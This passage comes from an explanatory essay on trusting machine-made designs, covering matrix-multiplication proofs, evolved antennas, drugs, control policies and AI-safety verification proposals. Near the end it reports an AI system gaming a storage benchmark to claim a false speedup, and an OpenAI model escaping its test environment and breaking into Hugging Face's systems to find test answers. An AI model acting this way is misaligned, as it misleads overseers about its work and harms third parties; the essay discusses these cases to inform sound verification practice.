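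Hopcroft and Kerr proved in 1971 that seven is the minimum, as did Winograd the same year (recounted in Tomar, 2026, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*). The answer to all three questions is therefore yes for this small problem.

Google DeepMind has built two systems that search for schemes for larger matrices. AlphaTensor, from 2022, uses reinforcement learning. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, has language models rewrite programs and keeps the programs that score well. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products. AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47, but it works only modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve then found one with 48 for complex numbers, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a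 scheme that also uses 48 products but avoids complex coefficients.

Reducing the number of multiplications from 49 to 48 saves 2% at one level of recursion. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes six levels, which raises the saving to about 12%. To check a 4-by-4 scheme, a program expands it and compares 4,096 coefficients with their correct values, 64 of which are 1 and the rest 0. Nobody has proved that 48 is the minimum.

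These checks cover only what the researchers decide to score. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a construction that works for every whole number n, but tested it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for every perfect square. One of its programs also did well for some other values of n, but not all. The researchers add that AlphaEvolve sometimes stumbled on a working solution without identifying the mathematical principle behind it.

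### What it took to prove that 23 is the minimum

Julian Laderman published a scheme in 1976 for multiplying 3-by-3 matrices with 23 products. A program can check it by comparing 729 coefficients. For 50 years, no one knew whether 22 products might be enough. In 2026 several groups raised the lower bound for arithmetic modulo 2 from 19 to 22, and Tomar then proved a lower bound of 23.

Each product in such a scheme multiplies a combination of entries from the first matrix by a combination from the second. Modulo 2, there are 2⁹ − 1 = 511 combinations of the first matrix's nine entries. Tomar showed that a scheme with 22 products would need 22 different combinations from the first matrix, which leaves about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets. This falls to 75,327,600 after removing sets that are equivalent by symmetry and sets that break limits on how many combinations of certain types a scheme can contain.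 A complete search showed that none of the remaining sets could be part of a correct scheme.

Proving that 22 products are too few took about 478,000 processor-hours, or 55 years on a single processor, even for such small matrices. Confirming that 23 are enough takes a fraction of a second. The proof calculation produced about 13 terabytes of certificates, so the programs discarded nearly all of them after checking.

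Tomar's work also shows how a check can go wrong. The first version of the proof ran most of the checks as compiled code, which is 100 to 1,000 times faster than Lean's kernel. Tomar got Lean to accept a proof of a false statement by using a small test program compiled from an out-of-date definition. The real proof guards against such mix-ups by recording a digital fingerprint of the compiled code. A second version has the kernel evaluate every check, so it doesn't depend on compiled checkers.

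The result also applies to schemes with integer coefficients, because replacing each coefficient with its remainder modulo 2 gives a scheme that works modulo 2. A coefficient of 1/2 has no such remainder, so a scheme with fractions might need fewer products. The minimum for those schemes is between 19 and 23. The earlier bound in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers* (2026) had already ruled out improving on Strassen's exponent of 2.807 by repeating a 3x3 integer scheme on ever larger blocks, since even 22 products would give an exponent of about 2.814.

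Another 2026 result limits how much any method can save as matrices grow. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a paper that OpenAI released in November with a proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n-by-n matrices of any fixed size, the paper gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For 4-by-4 matrices, that rounds up to 12, which is far too low to show whether 48 is close to the best. The Lean proof covers the exponent but not the bound for fixed sizes. People, including Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, have also worked through the method that reaches 9/4.

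These results all concern the number of multiplications, but additions and moving data also take time. *A 60-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3x3 Matrix Multiplication* (2025) aims to reduce the additions in schemes with 23 multiplications. Tomar's proof doesn't show whether 60 additions is the minimum. As with chip layouts, a design can be optimal on one measure without being the best overall.

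### Antennas and radio circuits

In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, called Space Technology 5, with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. The antennas look like bent paper clips. The algorithm varied the lengths and angles of a few connected wires, and a simulator calculated how each shape would radiate.

The engineers had a clear reference for the radio signal. At two frequencies, for instance, the gain had to be at least 1 in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis. A gain of 1 means the signal is as strong as it would be if the antenna radiated equally in all directions. A simulator or test chamber measures the gain only at selected angles. But the antenna is not much larger than the wavelength, so its signal can't change sharply between neighbouring angles, and closely spaced measurements are unlikely to miss a direction where the gain is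 too low. Untested conditions are riskier. For example, the satellite's body also reflects radio waves, so measuring the antenna alone isn't enough.

The requirements changed during the project when NASA moved the satellites to a different orbit, and the antenna the team had already designed no longer met them. The team revised the scoring and evolved a new antenna in about a month. A human designer's notes on the first antenna might have helped with such a change, but the new search was fast enough that the team didn't need them.

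Energy conservation gives a bound on the gain. The average gain over all directions can't exceed 1. The band between 40 and 80 degrees covers this share of a sphere:

(cos 40° − cos 80°) / 2 = (0.766 − 0.174) / 2 ≈ 0.296

Even an antenna that sent all its power evenly into this band would have a gain of only 1/0.296, or about 3.4. So any antenna that meets the requirement is within a factor of 3.4 of the best possible worst-case gain. This one-line calculation gives a loose bound.

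A group at Princeton University led by Kaushik Sengupta has used deep learning to design radio-frequency circuits. Parts of these circuits are patterns of metal on a grid, with each small square either filled or empty. Even a 16-by-16 grid allows 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, patterns. The group trained a neural network to predict how a pattern transmits and reflects signals, because fully simulating each candidate would be too slow. The network's estimate has the same role as AlphaChip's proxy cost. Errors in the estimate matter less because the group then fully simulated the chosen pattern and measured the manufactured circuit.

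Those measurements still cover a limited set of frequencies, temperatures, signal strengths and copies of the chip. Physics can rule out some problems between the measured points. Suppose engineers measure a circuit every 0.1 gigahertz around 30 gigahertz. If losses in the metal make every resonance at least 0.3 gigahertz wide, the measurements can't miss one that falls between two measured frequencies. No similar argument can rule out a manufacturing defect that affects one chip in 10,000. Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on effects missing from any netlist, would have been even harder to verify from a few measurements.

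Some parts of a radio circuit also have a known limit on quality. A matching network passes a signal into an amplifier with as little reflection as possible. If the amplifier's input acts like a resistance R and a capacitance C side by side, the Bode–Fano limit says that no lossless network can keep the reflected fraction of the signal's voltage below

e^(−1/(2BRC))

across a whole band of width B. With 50 ohms, 0.1 picofarads and a band from 30 to 100 gigahertz, this is about 0.24, so at least 5.7% of the power is reflected somewhere in the band. If a machine-made pattern reflects at most 7%, an engineer knows that little improvement is possible on this measure. There is no comparable formula for a complete amplifier with requirements for power, efficiency and size.

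### Drugs and proteins

Part of a drug's job is easy to specify. A designer may want a protein with a certain shape that sticks to a certain virus. A laboratory can determine the shape of the real protein with X-rays, compare it with the design atom by atom, and measure how strongly it binds. But a medicine also has to help patients without harming them, and nobody can list every possible harm in advance.

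Clinical trials fill part of this gap. Random assignment makes the patients who receive the drug comparable, on average, to those who don't, so the result doesn't depend on who or what designed the molecule. For example, Insilico Medicine used generative AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 who took a placebo.

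This is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short. Only 54 patients received any dose of the drug. If a side effect occurs in 1% of patients, the chance that none of the 54 would have it is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58%. Larger trials can detect rarer problems, but they also have limits. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below 1 in 1,000, which could still mean nearly 1,000 cases among a million users. Short trials can also miss effects that take a long time to appear. Merck withdrew Vioxx, a painkiller designed by people, in 2004 after a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

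Trials may also measure a substitute for the real goal. In 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built on a computer-designed protein. The main trial, with about 4,000 adults, compared the antibodies produced by SKYCovione with those from an existing vaccine, but didn't directly measure how many infections the new vaccine prevented. Antibody levels are probably a better guide to protection than proxy cost is to timing.

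There is hardly any limit to how good a drug could be. If a treatment cures 90% of patients, another can raise the cure rate by at most 10 percentage points, but it might also be much cheaper or have far fewer side effects. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10⁶⁰ possible drug-like molecules.

### Learned control policies

A control policy turns sensor readings into actions, such as how hard a car should brake. Engineers can state some requirements for it exactly, and for a small enough policy they can prove that it meets them. Here is an invented policy, where v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is the distance to an obstacle in metres, and the result is the deceleration in metres per second squared:

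deceleration = max(0, 0.5v − 0.1d)

Suppose the speed is between 20 and 30 and the distance is at most 50. The lowest deceleration comes from the lowest speed and the greatest distance, which gives 10 − 5 = 5, so the car will brake at 5 or more in every such situation, including untested ones. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved properties like this one for the neural networks in a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had only 300 hidden units, and such proofs become much harder as networks grow.

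A proven property may also be too weak. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres to stop, so proving that it brakes for an obstacle 50 metres away doesn't guarantee that it stops in time. No list of properties covers everything a car may meet on the road, such as a mattress or a police officer waving it through a red light.

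For larger policies, engineers mostly rely on simulation and test runs. To be 95% confident that serious failures happen less than once in a million hours, they need about three million hours of driving without one, in conditions like those in which people will use the car. Retraining the policy weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Tests of a policy are also harder to plan than tests of a drug dose, because the policy's own actions change what happens next. For example, a slightly late turn can put the car in a position it never reached in training.

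For simple driving tasks, we can calculate a bound on the best possible performance. If the tyres allow a deceleration of at most 9 metres per second squared, no policy can stop the car from 30 metres per second in less than 50 metres. A policy that stops it in 55 metres is therefore within 10% of the best possible. Nobody has such a bound for driving as a whole, where speed, comfort and safety all matter.

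### The cases side by side

| Design | Complete reference? | Sound and affordable check? | Bound on a better design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip layout | Nearly, for the placer's part of the work | Yes, within the accuracy of the physical models | Useful only for small blocks |
| Jacobian counterexample | Yes | Yes, a short calculation | Doesn't apply |
| Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Yes, if the formal statement is the intended one | Yes, in Lean | Doesn't apply |
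| Strassen's scheme for 2-by-2 matrices | Yes | Yes, 64 coefficients | Yes, 7 products is the minimum |
| Laderman's scheme for 3-by-3 matrices | Yes | Yes, 729 coefficients | 23 is the minimum with integer coefficients; with fractions it is between 19 and 23 |
| AlphaEvolve's scheme for 4-by-4 matrices | Yes | Yes, 4,096 coefficients | No proof that 48 is the minimum |
| NASA's evolved antenna | For the radio signal, but not for every condition in space | Partly, by simulation and measurement at selected points | Loose, from energy conservation |
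| Princeton's radio circuits | For the listed electrical targets | Partly, by simulation and measurement at selected points | Only for some parts, such as matching networks |
| Drug or protein | For shape and binding, but not for effects on patients | Trials estimate common effects but can miss rare or late harms | Only for single outcomes, such as the cure rate |
| Learned control policy | Only for stated properties | Proofs for small networks, otherwise tests of selected situations | Only for simple tasks |

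## What follows for trusting designs nobody can explain

An engineer can accept a layout that passes signoff without knowing why the placer produced it. Some AI safety researchers want to extend this reasoning to other machine-made designs and to the actions of AI systems. They argue that nobody has to be able to explain a design if an independent check shows that it does what people need. Critics reply that few fields outside chip layout have checks as good as signoff.

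### The case for proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers future AI systems that are more intelligent than people and possibly hostile to them. People couldn't rely on an explanation from such a system, because it might be lying. But however intelligent the system is, it can't prove something false, and proofs are easy to check. The checker for one proof language, Metamath, is only 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want dangerous equipment, such as a DNA synthesis machine, to run only when it has a proof of safety.

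They also argue that a system is open to attack unless its safety has been proved. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI might find it. This is true in principle, but a proof can exist and still be too long for anyone to find. A chip's grid is also finite, and usually nobody can prove that a layout is optimal. So engineers who fail to find a safety proof still don't know whether the system is safe.

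Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a scheme with three parts: a specification of which effects are acceptable, a model of the world that predicts the effects of an AI's output, and a verifier that shows the output meets the specification in the model. In chip design, the netlist, the timing constraints and the factory's rules serve as the specification. The calculations of resistance, capacitance and delay serve as the world model, and the signoff programs serve as the verifier. As with signoff, the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was made or whether anyone can interpret it.

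Dalrymple and colleagues don't insist on certainty. The verifier can give an upper limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can allow for its own errors. Suppose a plan has n steps and is provably safe in the model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The plan is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000, so a useful guarantee about a long plan needs a very accurate model.

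### Whether the model can match the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that such models will exist soon for the most serious threats. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only the software. Dickson notes that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an estimate that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Preventing every software failure would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

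Biology is harder still. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus will affect people would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, adds that biologists don't yet know what much of human RNA does.

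A commenter on Dickson's article objects that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed something narrower, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check each sequence against a list of those pathogens without simulating a body, but a new pathogen wouldn't be on the list. Rejecting anything similar to a listed pathogen would stop some new ones but also block harmless orders, much as design rules reject some harmless shapes. Such a rule can be worth having even though it doesn't define harm.

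Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write a model, but it doesn't make the model accurate.

Since 2024, AI has become much better at writing proofs. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, as de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes formal methods as within practical reach in a way they weren't five years earlier. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and doubted only that it would soon help enough with the models and the data those models need.

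The British research agency ARIA is funding work on Dalrymple's approach. ARIA (2025) dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems for this work because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. Ammann reported in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that an early international agreement to require such checks for powerful AI had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where some requirements are short, such as Tegmark and Omohundro's example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Ammann also notes that verified software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter.

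### Is checking easier than making?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano holds that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. For instance, testing whether a graphics processor is good is much easier than building one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the simpler example of a sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve. If Christiano is right, people could delegate difficult research to AI systems and check the results.

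Wentworth (2024) disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared to Christiano*. Wentworth expects that close study of almost any household object, such as a chair or a refrigerator, would reveal flaws that the owner would have paid to avoid. For example, a badly positioned screen can cause a sore neck hours later, and the owner may not connect the two. Buyers overlook such flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects AI safety research by AI systems to have hidden flaws for the same reason.

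A proof wouldn't necessarily help. If an AI gave Wentworth a proof that one refrigerator was the best choice for his long-term values, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about those values were correct.

Several commenters reply that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than making, not that it is easy. Someone who can't find every flaw in a chair is still better off buying one than building one. This is a good reason to delegate when the hidden flaws are minor. Wentworth answers that delegating to dangerous AI is unsafe if even one property necessary for survival is hard to check.

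Checking something can even be harder than making it. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop. A buyer can still reject any program that isn't clearly going to stop and ask for a simpler one, just as CompCert's validator may reject correct code that it can't confirm. This is safe, but the buyer may never get a product that works. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a test in which blocking most of an AI agent's unsafe actions didn't reliably lead to safely completed tasks.

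A hostile designer could also hide a flaw on purpose. Finding a security hole may be very hard, but whoever finds one can prove it by breaking in. A buyer could therefore pay several rivals to attack a design, and could judge their claims without understanding it. This doesn't work for flaws that take years to appear. One commenter on Wentworth's article mentions hydrogenated vegetable oil, which was sold long before its problems became clear.

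### Who writes the reference

Both sides accept that a check is useful when there is a complete reference. They disagree about how often people can write one.

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, divide the problem into two gaps, one between the written requirements and what people want, and the other between the model used for testing and the real world. Both gaps can close for a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, because the requirement is simply that the output equals (x + y) mod 256, and there are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs to test. But this covers only the arithmetic. Speed, power consumption and heat tolerance each need further requirements and models.

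Krentsel and colleagues' main example of a failure is a program for storing data. An AI system had to make it faster and reported about six times the original speed. The test data came from a predictable formula, so the new program kept only the formula's starting number and recalculated each value on request instead of storing the data. The researchers admit they hadn't thought to write down that a storage program must store what users give it.

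AlphaChip has an advantage over that system because it starts with a netlist that someone has already written and checked. Other tasks that preserve an existing design have the same advantage. A compiler must preserve the behaviour of the source code, and an AI that translates a program into another language can use the old program as its reference. The old program may contain mistakes, but it settles thousands of small questions that nobody would think to write down. An AI that designs a new product from a short request has no such reference.

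AI can translate a request into formal requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that these usually have correct syntax but often have the wrong meaning, so a proof based on them could give false confidence. *Intent Formalization* (2026) identifies checking the requirements as the main bottleneck, because only the user can say whether they are right.

Even a correct requirement can leave out the purpose of a program. The zlib theorem states that compressing a file of less than one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original, but it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy it. The AI's version presumably does compress files, since it also passed zlib's ordinary tests.

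### What a poorer design costs, and who pays

Even a complete reference doesn't show whether a better design was possible. Suppose a chip's layout wastes 5 watts, and a company runs 100,000 of the chips continuously for five years. They waste about 22 million kilowatt-hours, or about $1.75 million at 8 cents each. A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, pays for this itself, so it has a reason to try another placer if that costs less than the likely saving. A company that buys its chips pays for the waste in the seller's design, but it can measure a rival product before its next order. In both cases the company loses only money, and it can avoid the loss with a later chip.

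A medical treatment, by contrast, could easily pass a placebo trial despite being worse than an existing treatment. Suppose a new treatment cures 70% of patients, an existing one cures 80%, and 30% recover without treatment. By the usual statistical standards, a placebo trial needs only about 20 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing that the new treatment works. A trial against the existing treatment needs about 290 in each group to have the same chance of showing that the new one is worse. For every 1,000 patients who switched to the new treatment, 100 more would stay ill.

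The patients bear this loss without seeing it, because someone who takes the new treatment and stays ill can't know whether the old one would have worked. Doctors may treat too few patients to notice the difference. A regulator should therefore normally require a comparison with the best available treatment, unless the new one has some other advantage, such as a much lower price or fewer side effects.

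Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, in which a company must convince experts that its product meets agreed safety standards. But a product can meet a minimum standard and still be worse than its rivals. Wentworth's argument about household goods also applies here. If buyers can't see a difference in quality, sellers gain little by improving it, so published comparisons give sellers a reason to improve.

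### Losing the ability to compete

People may lose the skill to make layouts good enough to reveal weaknesses in machine-made ones. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres and on the L-shaped industrial block, layouts made by people showed how much better the machine-made ones could have been. If companies stopped employing people who can do this, researchers could compare machине-made layouts only with each other, and might miss a weakness they all shared.

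Other software can replace some of this competition. Cadence's placer used less wire than the human layouts in most of Cheng and colleagues' tests. Engineers stopped arranging standard cells by hand long ago, and they can still compare the programs that do it. Old human layouts can serve as baselines, but they become less useful as chip technology changes.

Losing the ability to write references would be more serious, because a better placer can't make up for a missing requirement. Ammann expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. Tegmark and Omohundro also want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

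Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could look for cases in which two possible specifications disagree. For instance, the self-driving car in the earlier example can meet its braking requirement and still hit the obstacle, which would violate a requirement to stop in time. Once a program finds such a case, a person can choose between the two requirements without being able to design the car's controls.

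However, the program can help only with questions that its model covers. If the model leaves out wet roads, someone with experience of driving or brakes has to think of them. Ammann lists tools for finding hidden assumptions as one of the programme's goals, so there is little evidence yet of how far they can replace experience. A chip company could maintain this experience by having engineers lay out one block by hand in each project, which would also give it a recent human layout to compare with the machine's.

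### When the checker is also an AI

If people can't understand the checker either, they have only replaced one opaque system with another. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this by letting AI write the code and the proof but not the proof checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker, and people need to understand only those lines. Lean (2026) lists at least four kernels, or proof checkers, for its language. They were written separately, in three programming languages, and anyone can add another.

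AI can still do the difficult part of the search. Suppose a controller halves the gap between a room's temperature and its target at every step. The square of the gap falls to a quarter of its previous value each time, so the temperature must approach the target. Engineers call a quantity that always falls in this way a Lyapunov function. For a complicated controller, a neural network may find one when a person can't. As Ammann explains, a small, trusted program can then check the result without relying on the network.

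This works only if someone has stated the property formally. Judging whether a program does what a customer asked for in plain English is less precise, and companies may give that job to AI reviewers. Krentsel and colleagues warn that additional reviewers can catch ordinary mistakes, but reviewers who rely on the same incomplete requirements may all miss the same omission.

Researchers can test an AI checker on designs with deliberate faults, as they did in AIChipBench. This shows how often the checker misses the kinds of faults people thought to include. The same test is useful for ordinary software, since the commercial equivalence checkers with 12 confirmed bugs weren't AI systems. If a checker supplies a certificate with its answer, as a SAT solver can, people can check the certificate instead of trusting the checker.

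### Tests for a buyer or regulator

Before accepting a design that nobody can explain, a buyer or regulator can ask for a written reference, an independent checker, unseen final tests, public baselines and repeated runs.

Someone should write the reference before the design exists, as with the Lean statement of the Jacobian conjecture. The reference should also state the conditions in which the product has to work. Krentsel and colleagues recommend having reviewers search for bad designs that still meet the requirements. For example, a reviewer of the zlib theorem might soon think of the program that does nothing. If reviewers keep finding such designs, a pass is weak evidence that a design is good. An explanation would then be useful because it could suggest what else to test.

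The buyer or a third party should run the checker and confirm that the seller delivers the same product that was checked. Dickson points out that a proof about one machine is no use if the machine in the room has a different circuit board. For a chip, the buyer can compare a digital fingerprint of the checked mask file with that of the file the factory receives. A finished machine may need a physical inspection.

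The final tests should use inputs that the designer has never seen and cannot access. Keeping them out of reach can be difficult when the designer is an AI agent. Krentsel and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. Testers also need to limit how many designs a seller can submit. If each faulty design has a 5% chance of passing, a seller who submits 20 different faulty designs has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

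When the seller claims quality as well as correctness, the buyer needs a baseline to compare the design against. The seller should publish results on tasks that rivals can also attempt, with the same measurements and a similar budget. This comparison measures only how far the design falls short of its best known rival. A buyer who just needs a chip to run at a certain speed can skip it.

Repeated runs are necessary when a designer's results vary. Suppose one placer always leaves the worst signal 100 picoseconds late, while another is equally likely to leave it 60 or 160 picoseconds late. The second is worse on average, at 110, but a company that runs it five times and keeps the best layout has a 97% chance of getting 60. Sellers should therefore report every run, so that buyers can estimate the best result from as many runs as they can do. The average and the worst case matter more when people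 have to live with every result, as passengers in a self-driving car do.

Products exposed to people and weather need further checks after acceptance, because nobody can be sure the reference is complete. Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software to a small group first, monitoring it, and being ready to withdraw it. A factory, too, can make a small batch of chips before starting full production. The buyer or regulator should ask for much stronger evidence before accepting a product that can't be withdrawn, such as an engineered microbe released into the wild.
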